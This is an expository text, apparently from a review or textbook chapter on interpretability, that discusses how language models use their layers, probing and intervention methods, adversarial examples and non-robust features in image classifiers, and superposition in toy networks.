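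Other work finds a similar rise and fall. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study in which the similarity between languages in multilingual models grew until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then declined. Another review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), reports that the choice of output language depends on a fairly small set of latents in the final layers, which pick up information about the language from the early layers. A running sum makes this possible because it can hold the information while the middle layers compute something else.

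The representations that languages share in the middle layers aren't entirely neutral between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual latents for "large" often promote the English word more directly than its equivalents in other languages, which rely more on language-specific latents. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output.

### Middle layers and final layers

If late layers specialise in producing the next token, their activations should be less useful for other purposes. Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested this in *Layer by Layer* (2025) on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

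They also compared five vision transformers. Four were trained on labels or on tasks other than predicting the next part of an image, and their layers became steadily better at classifying images up to the last one. The fifth learned to predict the next patch of an image from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next token, and its middle layers were best at classifying images. This suggests that the rise and fall comes from the training task more than from language itself, though a single model is weak evidence.

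The best layer also depends on how one summarises a text's activations. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, ran probes on 25 models and 13 datasets. When they averaged the activations of all the tokens, an early layer did best in 61% of runs. When they used only the special token that BERT-like models place at the start of a text, a late layer did best in 67%. Across 383 comparisons, mostly on small BERT-type models, always choosing the best layer instead of the last would have improved scores by only 3 percentage points. The advantage of middle layers is therefore less general than the earlier results suggest, though only four of the 25 models were decoder-only transformers, the design used in models such as Meta's Llama.

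Researchers use the *logit lens* to observe how late layers shift towards predicting particular tokens. It applies the model's final regression to the running sum at an earlier layer. Csordás and colleagues used it to show that a model's provisional predictions start to approach its final ones about halfway through the layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers mostly predict common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. Predictions of grammatical words such as "the" tend to settle earlier than predictions of words that carry more content.

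Late layers may still contain the more general information. *Where meaning lives* (2026) found that final layers were rarely the best place to read properties of word meaning with a linear probe, but warned against concluding that the information was gone.

### Whether deeper models take more steps

A language model with more layers could in principle build longer chains of results. Csordás and colleagues looked for such chains in several models, mainly a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects, including on later tokens, while skipping one in the second half affected the current prediction but had very little effect on later tokens. The second half seems mostly to refine the next prediction rather than compute results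 for reuse.

They then tested whether harder problems made more use of late layers. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens, and compared this average across questions with different numbers of steps and mathematics problems of different difficulty. The average did not rise with the number of steps or the difficulty, though they used only 20 examples at each level. A comparison of two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was consistent with this. The larger model's activations were easiest to predict from layers at the same relative depth in the smaller one, so the larger model may spread the same computation over more layers.

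Later studies largely support this. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found underused layers in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including some trained for reasoning. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) also reports that the split between layers that build up features and layers that settle the output differs across model families.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. In the models they measured, the first and last layers changed the direction of the running sum sharply, while most middle layers changed it by similar small amounts. The changes were smaller in deeper models. The part of the prediction error that depends on depth was roughly proportional to 1 / (number of layers). This would be expected if many layers made similar estimates whose errors partly cancelled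 out, since averaging *n* independent estimates divides the squared error by *n*.

These results are compatible with a Texas step. Two steps can fit in the first half of a model, and a few layers that look up a state would barely change an average over all tokens. But the results are evidence against the idea that every layer builds something more abstract from the one before.

Longer chains may not follow the expected order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four steps that the models answered correctly, along with each step asked separately. To find out what a layer contained, they copied its activations into a different prompt and recorded what the model generated. The table shows the average earliest layer at which they could read each result in Llama 3 8B. They read the first intermediate result at the last token of the question's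 subject, and the final answer at the last token of the question.

| Steps in the question | First intermediate result | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-step questions, the order is the same as in the Dallas example. In four-step questions, the final answer becomes readable before the first intermediate result. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including likely answers, and that later layers select among them. Readouts from early layers are noisy, but the four-step result held when the researchers filtered out doubtful ones. The early recall seems to contribute to the answer, because disrupting the early activations at the end of the question made the correct answer less probable. The probability fell more for weaker models and longer chains.

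### Readable but unused

A probe can detect a property in a layer that doesn't use it, and the running sum makes this problem worse. If layer 5 adds a property to the sum, a probe may still detect it at layer 20, even if no layer in between has used it. So a high score at layer 20 is weak evidence of what layer 20 does. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 on this problem. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require, and Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much a property matters to the model's behaviour.

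Elazar and colleagues tested this with *amnesic probing*, which removes a property and then checks whether the model does worse. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If a linear probe reads the property along direction *w*, the new activations are

*h*(new) = *h* − (*h* · *w* / *w* · *w*) *w*

If a layer has two units, with *h* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), then *h* · *w* = 2 and *w* · *w* = 1, so *h*(new) = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product *h*(new) · *w* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the probe can no longer detect the property. Other directions may also encode it, so researchers train a new probe and repeat the step until no linear probe succeeds.

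If the model's predictions then get worse, that is evidence that the model was using the property or something removed along with it. If they don't, the model may still have been using the property, because it may have another copy elsewhere or another way to reach the same answer.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the *indirect effect* of an internal value as the model's output when that value is normal minus its output when the value is changed. If suppressing the Texas latents lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.8 to 0.1, their indirect effect would be 0.7. A probe can't measure this effect because it doesn't change the model's internal values.

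A large effect from suppressing the Texas latents shows that they matter, but not what they do. Suppressing them might remove a step in the reasoning, or it might disrupt everything connected with Texas. Replacing them with California latents is a better test. If they are a step in the reasoning, the model should give one particular new answer, which general disruption would be unlikely to produce.

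An intervention on one part of a network also changes how the rest behaves. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to that region recovered. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a part that researchers remove, which makes the part look less important than it was.

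With a transcoder, some apparent confirmations are also automatic. In their interventions on Claude, Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so changes in latents before that layer were bound to match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, but even those can leave the mechanism unclear. In the example about opposites, the latents for "opposite" seem to act mainly by changing which tokens the model attends to, and the graphs can't trace this because they treat attention as fixed.

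## Adversarial examples: patterns that predict the label and mean nothing to people

People can recognise most of the learned features described so far, such as curves, car wheels and the state of Texas. Image classifiers also use patterns that people can't see. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In the best-known case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so little that it looked the same to people, but a network that had recognised the panda in the original classified the altered version as a gibbon.

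### The size of the change

Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, dogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, limited the total change to 0.5, measured as

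√(sum of the squared changes)

Spread evenly, that changes each number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps between no brightness and full brightness. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95% of the test photographs correctly when they were unaltered and none of them correctly under attack.

A logistic regression on the same 3,072 numbers shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker subtracts 0.009 from each number with a positive weight and adds 0.009 to each number with a negative weight. The log-odds fall by 3,072 × 0.009 × 0.1, or about 2.8, which lowers a probability of 80% to 20%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the log-odds by only 0.05.

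An attacker calculates the slope of a deep network's error with respect to every pixel, uses the slopes to change the image slightly, and repeats, keeping the total change within the limit. This is much like feature visualization, except that it starts from a photograph and stays close to it.

### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks work because networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. If the label *y* is either 1 or −1, a feature *f* is *useful* when

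average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0

It is *robust* when it stays useful even if an attacker makes the worst allowed change, δ, to every input:

average of [ lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second.

Suppose *f* is a weighted sum of the pixels and *y* · *f*(*x*) averages 0.4. A change of total size 0.5 to the pixels can lower that average by at most 0.5 times the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If the length is 0.2, the average under attack is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the feature is robust. If the length is 4, the average is 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, so the feature now predicts the wrong label on average. Faint patterns tend to be fragile because a pattern that barely varies from one photograph to the next needs large weights to reach a variance of 1, and those weights also magnify the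 attacker's change.

Such a feature is very close to a term in a logistic regression. In this framework, a classifier takes a weighted sum of its features, adds a bias and picks the label by the sign of the result. An analyst could in principle write a non-robust feature into an equation by listing 3,072 pixel weights, but would have no reason to choose those weights and couldn't say what the term measured. Ordinary training weights features only by how well they help predict the label, so a faint pattern can get as large a weight as a cat's ears. This framework's definition of a feature is about as broad as Olah and colleagues' definition.

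### A training set without the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a deep network's last hidden layer as its features, because the final step is a regression on them. They first tried to build a training set in which only robust features would be useful. This required a network that had already learned such features, so they used *adversarial training*. At each step, they altered the training images to fool the network and then trained it on the altered versions.

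Then, for each training photograph of, for example, a cat, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last-layer activations nearly matched those for the cat. They labelled the result "cat". Any other features in the random photograph had no connection with the label. As a control, they built a second set the same way, using an ordinary network's activations. The table shows how networks did on ordinary test photographs, before and after attacks of two sizes.

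| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust set withstood about half of the smaller attacks, although its own training involved no attacks. Vulnerability therefore depends on the features in the data as well as on the training method.

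The protection is much weaker than adversarial training gives, and it looked weaker still in later tests. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that could change every number in an image by up to 8/255. The network trained on the robust set got 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues think the non-robust features had come back, because when they used the new network's activations to build another training set, the images looked like those in the control set. So even building a training set to favour certain features doesn't determine which features a network will learn.

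### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The other experiment removed the cues that people can see. It had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Give each training photograph a new label at random, so that a cat might become a "dog".
3. Change the photograph very slightly, until the network classifies it as a dog.
4. Train a new network on these altered images and their new labels, and on nothing else.
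5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, the training set looks like ordinary photographs with random labels. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It reached 87.9% on ImageNet photographs of animals in nine groups.

The new network could not have learned this from whiskers or ears, because cats appeared about equally often under every label. The images labelled "dog" had only the small changes in common. If those changes had only exploited a quirk of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing that helped it classify unaltered photographs, and would have scored about 10%. The patterns it learned must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs. A coincidence in the training photographs can't explain the result either, since neither network had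 trained on the test photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which they gave each image the label of the next category, so that all the cats were labeled "deer". A network that learned from whiskers would then label every test cat a deer. The new network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 64.4% of the animals correctly. Crawford and colleagues got similar results on CIFAR-10, with 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for shifted ones.

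If different networks learn the same patterns, that would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the images with shifted labels. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Patterns that help on some images and mislead on others

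In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five kinds of medical image. The new networks scored 59% on tissue samples, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on a test for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. On retinal scans, an ordinary network scored 83% and an adversarially trained one 73%, so the fragile patterns seem to add about ten points. But when the researchers blurred the scans, added noise or changed the contrast, the ordinary network's average score fell to 28%, while the adversarially trained network's fell only to 61%. A pattern that predicts the label in one hospital's images can still predict it poorly in images from a different scanner, though Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial changes.

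Fragile patterns may also cause mistakes on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust network alone on 4.3%. Filtering the finest detail out of the photographs that only the robust network got right let the ordinary network classify 32% of them correctly. Part of that gain was unavoidable, because the ordinary network had started with every one of these photographs wrong, so any change in its answers could only raise its score.

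Zhang and colleagues then moved the fine detail from a misclassified photograph onto a different one, and the model gave the second photograph the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. When they put the detail back into its original photograph, the model gave the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The detail's effect depends on the rest of the image, so it behaves more like an interaction in a regression than like a separate term.

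### Leaks and bugs

The journal *Distill* published a set of replies to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. The tiny changes may have contained faint traces of things that people can see, such as slightly more dog-like fur. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces accounted for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the random-label experiment. These traces are less likely to explain the result when the labels are shifted, because the visible content then strongly favours the wrong answer.

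Eric Wallace objected that the small changes came from a network trained on correct labels, so they could have carried information learned from those labels. According to Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried the information.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks don't use predictive patterns. He looked for image changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained from different random starts. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time, but made a newly trained network give the intended wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. A new network trained on the changed images with shifted labels also learned nothing useful, classifying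 2.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% with the standard attack.

He also built a problem with no fragile patterns. Each image was all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A classifier can solve this using overall brightness alone, and an attacker would have to change every pixel by about 0.9 to fool it. After a single pass through the data, a network was robust. But once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test image.

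Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to explain every attack this way. If some attacks exploit useful features, then fixing the bugs won't get rid of adversarial examples. That is a fair defence of their main claim, but it doesn't show how common each kind of attack is.

Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four more copies of a network from different starting points. They counted a change as a bug if it barely affected the copies' answers. When attackers could alter each number by at most 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks came close to being bugs, moving the copies' answers less than a tenth as far as they would move between two ordinary photographs with the two labels. At the more usual limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did, so most attacks of that strength seem to exploit patterns that separately trained networks share. The bugs were also easy to disrupt, as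 small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes restored the correct answer for 86% of a set made by Nakkiran's method.

### Useful for labels and little else

A pattern that predicts labels may be of little use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built robust and non-robust image sets much as Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained networks on them without labels, using three tasks: matching two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear probe to predict the category from each network's activations, and divided its accuracy by that of a probe on a network trained the same way on ordinary photographs.

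On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these tasks and ordinary training with labels was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. On a larger set of photographs, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13. Adversarial examples also transferred well between models of different designs trained on the same task, but poorly between models trained on different tasks, even when the models had the same design. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

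This is evidence against the idea that these patterns are a basic part of the photographs that any good learner would find. The result with wrong labels still stands, because patterns can predict a category without helping to fill in a missing patch, just as a regression term can be excellent for predicting one disease and worthless for another.

### Artefacts

People who debated these results mostly took non-robust features to be either random noise or real patterns in the data. Buckner suggested that some of them may be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that an instrument produces when it interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to change pitch as the train passes, though the horn itself doesn't change. This effect misleads people who don't know about it, but once understood, it can be used to measure speed.

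Buckner's closest comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon, the overshoot that appears when one approximates a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. In a heartbeat recording, it could help someone find the rhythm but could lead to a serious mistake in setting a pacemaker's voltage. The layers of a network also transform a signal many times, and may leave predictive traces of their own.

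To tell an artefact from a discovery, Buckner recommends classifying non-robust features and finding out which network designs and settings produce each type. Researchers did this with the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images, which they traced to one step in the network and could then reduce. Buckner also recommends *triangulation*, analysing the same data with very different methods. A pattern that appears under several methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

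By that test, the evidence is mixed. Networks of several designs learned from the same altered images, so the patterns aren't peculiar to one design. Li and colleagues' results suggest that many of the patterns depend on training with labels. Nakkiran's bugs fail the test because they don't carry over even to a second copy of the same network.

A sensible feature and an odd one can also fit the data equally well. Nakkiran pointed out that for any robust feature, one can define another that agrees with it on all natural images but changes as soon as someone alters a pixel. This second feature counts as useful and non-robust whatever the data are like, so he considered the definition of useful, non-robust features empty. Buckner compares a similar construction to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which means green before a certain date or blue after it, so that until that date every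 green emerald is also grue.

Ilyas and colleagues admitted that their definition was too broad, but argued that features combining a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one couldn't explain their experiments. A small attack on such a feature changes mainly the useless part, so a network that learned from those changes would fail on ordinary photographs.

### Whether a feature must mean something to people

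Buckner points out that many birds see differences in feather colour that most people can't, and these differences are real properties of the feathers. So a pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't perceive it. The line between patterns that are meaningful to people and patterns that are meaningless to them isn't sharp either. In a study he describes, Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked which label a computer would choose, and people guessed correctly much more often than chance.

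In the terms used earlier, a non-robust feature has a vehicle in the last hidden layer, and its content is something about dog photographs, for instance, that nobody can describe. Requiring features to be meaningful to people would exclude part of what the network uses to reach its answers. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that, as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. For example, a heat map that highlights a blood vessel could look sensible while the network was using a faint pattern in the same place.

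Researchers can reduce the problem by changing the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, cite earlier work in which adversarially trained networks had more units that matched human concepts. These networks lose some accuracy on ordinary images, as with the retinal scans.

### Overlapping directions

Another explanation is that adversarial examples exploit *superposition*, in which a layer represents more properties than it has units by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Activating one property therefore slightly activates others. These effects are small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can slightly change many unrelated properties at once so that the effects add up.

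Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they could calculate the best attack from the directions. The attacks they found by following slopes had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted ones, where 1 means identical. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when their directions were arranged differently, and 98% of the time when patterns in the data had forced them into the same arrangement. In image classifiers, the overlaps predicted the attacks well when they squeezed ten classes into two dimensions, but poorly with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is always the cause.

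On this account, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions lie near it. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute fragility mainly to the data, but the two views may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes networks drop non-robust features because those features interfere the most with others.

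Gorton and Lewis suggest that even the result with wrong labels is consistent with superposition, if the small changes activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves. They found that adversarial training reduced superposition in small networks, and an indirect measure suggested that it did the same in an image classifier. When they increased superposition directly in the small networks, vulnerability generally rose. They couldn't test this in the image classifier because they had no way to control its superposition.

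## A small network that stores more features than it has units

The InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is polysemantic. Most hidden units in language models seem to be polysemantic too. No single name fits such a unit, so an explanation built from named units would leave out much of the network. This is the main reason researchers began to look for features in directions rather than in single units.

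Work on word vectors had already pointed that way. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which a word appears. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite a famous result from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that people could do arithmetic with these lists:

vector(king) − vector(man) + vector(woman) ≈ vector(queen)

This makes sense if each vector is a sum of parts. If "king" is royal + male and "queen" is royal + female, then subtracting male and adding female turns "king" into "queen". No position in the vector has to stand for royalty. Rotating all the vectors and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate would leave the program's behavior unchanged, so the individual positions in a word vector have no special status. The same is true of the residual stream of a language model. Hidden units are different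 because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the activations of a whole layer:

*h*(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*x*) · *d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction for property *i*, and *a*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly the input *x* has that property. Only the addition is linear, and each strength *a*ᵢ(*x*) can be a complicated function of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a dog.

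Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept has a direction like this, from a weak version, in which only some do. Linear probes and steering support the weak version, but the strong version has known counterexamples, including properties that lie along curves.

A layer with 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of units. Superposition uses these extra directions, but it causes *interference* between properties whose directions overlap.

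The idea is older than the toy model that made it well known. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits early versions to Arora and colleagues and to Gabriel Goh, who studied word vectors and similar representations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arora and colleagues proved a result for a simplified model of text: the vector of a word with several meanings is roughly the sum of a vector for each meaning, with each vector weighted by how common its meaning is.

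### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would ever produce superposition, so they built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of *n* numbers, and each number is one feature by definition. A feature is 0 with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to pass the list through a middle layer of only *m* numbers and then rebuild it:

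*h* = *Wx*  and  *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction in the middle layer. The same directions serve to read the features out again, by taking the dot product of *h* with each direction, adding a bias and applying the ReLU. Training minimises

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

over many inputs, where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. In one set of runs, with 20 features and a middle layer of five, each feature was 30% less important than the one before, and the researchers changed the sparsity from run to run.

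An example with three features and a middle layer of two shows how the network can succeed. Let the directions be 120 degrees apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0),  *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. With the biases at zero, the network gives these results:

| Features | Middle layer | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
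| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the output is exactly right. When two features are equally active, each comes out at half strength. If one is much weaker, it disappears from the output. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and Shi and colleagues point out that no method could then distinguish the result from that of an input with no active features.

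When two features are active, the middle layer still holds all the information, but the ReLU readout can't extract it. If at most two features are ever active, subtracting the lowest of the three readouts from each of them and dividing by 1.5 recovers the features. For example, this turns 0.5, 0.5, −1 into 1, 1, 0. So whether a layer "has" a feature depends partly on which ways of reading the layer one allows.

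Sparsity helps because it makes two or more features rarely active at once. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on 13.5% of inputs, and two or more are active on only 0.7%. If each is instead active on half of inputs, two or more are active on half of all inputs.

### What changed as the inputs became sparser

With five features, a middle layer of two and no sparsity, the trained network represented only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues removed the final ReLU, the network never used superposition and represented only the most important features, because negative interference then counted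 as error too.

In the pentagon, unlike in the triangle, an active feature produces false positive readings for its two neighbours, because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove these readings but would also cut the true reading from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks used slightly negative biases, and longer directions made up for part of the loss.

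To find out when sharing helps, the researchers also trained networks with two features and a single unit in the middle layer. Shi and colleagues work out a simple case in which each feature is on with probability *p* and otherwise off. If the network stores one feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the other, the squared error summed over both features averages *p*. If it gives the two features opposite directions, it fails only when both are on, and the average is 2*p*². At *p* = 0.05, sharing reduces the average error from 0.05 to 0.005.

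The trained networks ignored a feature, stored it in superposition or gave it its own dimension, and they switched abruptly between these outcomes as sparsity and importance varied. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved a version without biases exactly. He found that some of these changes are smooth, and that when two features are both important and often active, the network can give them the same direction and confuse them.

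Larger versions produced more shapes. With 400 equally important features and a middle layer of 30, Elhage and colleagues calculated each feature's share of a dimension. For directions of length 1 this is

share of feature *i* = 1 / Σⱼ (*d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)²

where the sum includes the feature itself. In the triangle, the share is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The shares clustered at a few values, each of which corresponds to an arrangement:

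| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Features in different groups were perpendicular, so they didn't interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and partly a quirk of the toy model. Several outside researchers reproduced the basic results, though one found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions.

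### Storing and computing

To model a network that computes something new instead of only copying its input, Elhage and colleagues trained another network, with 40 ReLU units, to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were often active, each unit responded to only one feature. As the features became sparser, more units responded to several, until all the units were highly polysemantic.

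Later experiments show that such a result is easy to misread. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Braun and colleagues in which 50 units seemed to apply a ReLU to 100 features better than they could by handling 50 perfectly and dropping the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features slightly in the target, and that the advantage vanished without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and raised the errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them, which penalizes large errors more. This time the units did share the features, with each feature using five to seven units and each unit serving 10 to 12 features.

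### The "dedicated unit" definition

Saying that a real network has more features than units requires a way to count features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. Under the first, which Ilyas and colleagues use, any function of the input is a feature, so "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes, for example, an unfamiliar chemical structure that AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein shapes, might have discovered. They tentatively settled on the third, in which a feature is a property that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing".

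They called this definition "slightly circular", and the word "dedicate" makes it so. Suppose a much larger network still has one unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The network may still be too small to give each its own unit, or the unit may be dedicated to a single odd property, "cat face or car front". Anyone who prefers the first explanation must already believe that cat faces and car fronts are separate features, which the definition was supposed to determine.

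The word "reliably" partly solves this problem. If many large networks have a unit for cat faces and hardly any have one for the combination, cat faces meet the definition without anyone having to decide in advance that they are a feature. Curve detectors pass this test because researchers have found them in a range of image classifiers. But Elhage and colleagues concede that even very large networks may keep many features in superposition, and that the definition is unhelpful for features that researchers have seen only in superposition. Those are the features that superposition is meant to explain. The definition also makes one network's features depend on what another network would do, and perhaps nobody will ever train that other network.

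These problems do not arise in the toy model, because the experimenters supplied its features. Its inputs stand for the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature already has its own unit. In that respect, *x*₁ is like a term in a regression. The toy model shows how a network could store a known list of sparse features in too few units. It provides no evidence that a real network has such a list, or that Texas or cat faces would be on it.

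Even in the toy model, the network's directions don't always match the supplied features. When two features were always active together and the middle layer had too little room, the network stored a single direction for their sum and lost the difference between them. Someone who saw only the middle layer would count the two features as one.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

Polysemantic units can arise without superposition, although people often treat them as proof of it. For example, a layer with two units might represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so a linear probe can read each feature without interference from the other.

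Chance can have a similar effect. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with enough units to give each feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes made one unit the best fit for several features, and training with a penalty that favours sparse activations could keep those features on the same unit.

A unit can also look polysemantic because people are using the wrong description. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by computing (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, and a unit that responds to the intermediate sum *x* + *y* would seem to respond to two separate things. People can also see a single meaning where there is none. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a recognisable pattern about as often as those for a trained unit. According to Shi and colleagues,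 nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition rather than other causes.

### Superposition in larger networks

Barez and colleagues (2026) still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Some observations fit it well. In InceptionV1, for example, the proportion of polysemantic units rises with depth. Elhage and colleagues would expect this, because features in later layers, such as floppy ears, are sparser than features in early layers, such as edges. But researchers already knew about this pattern, and it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

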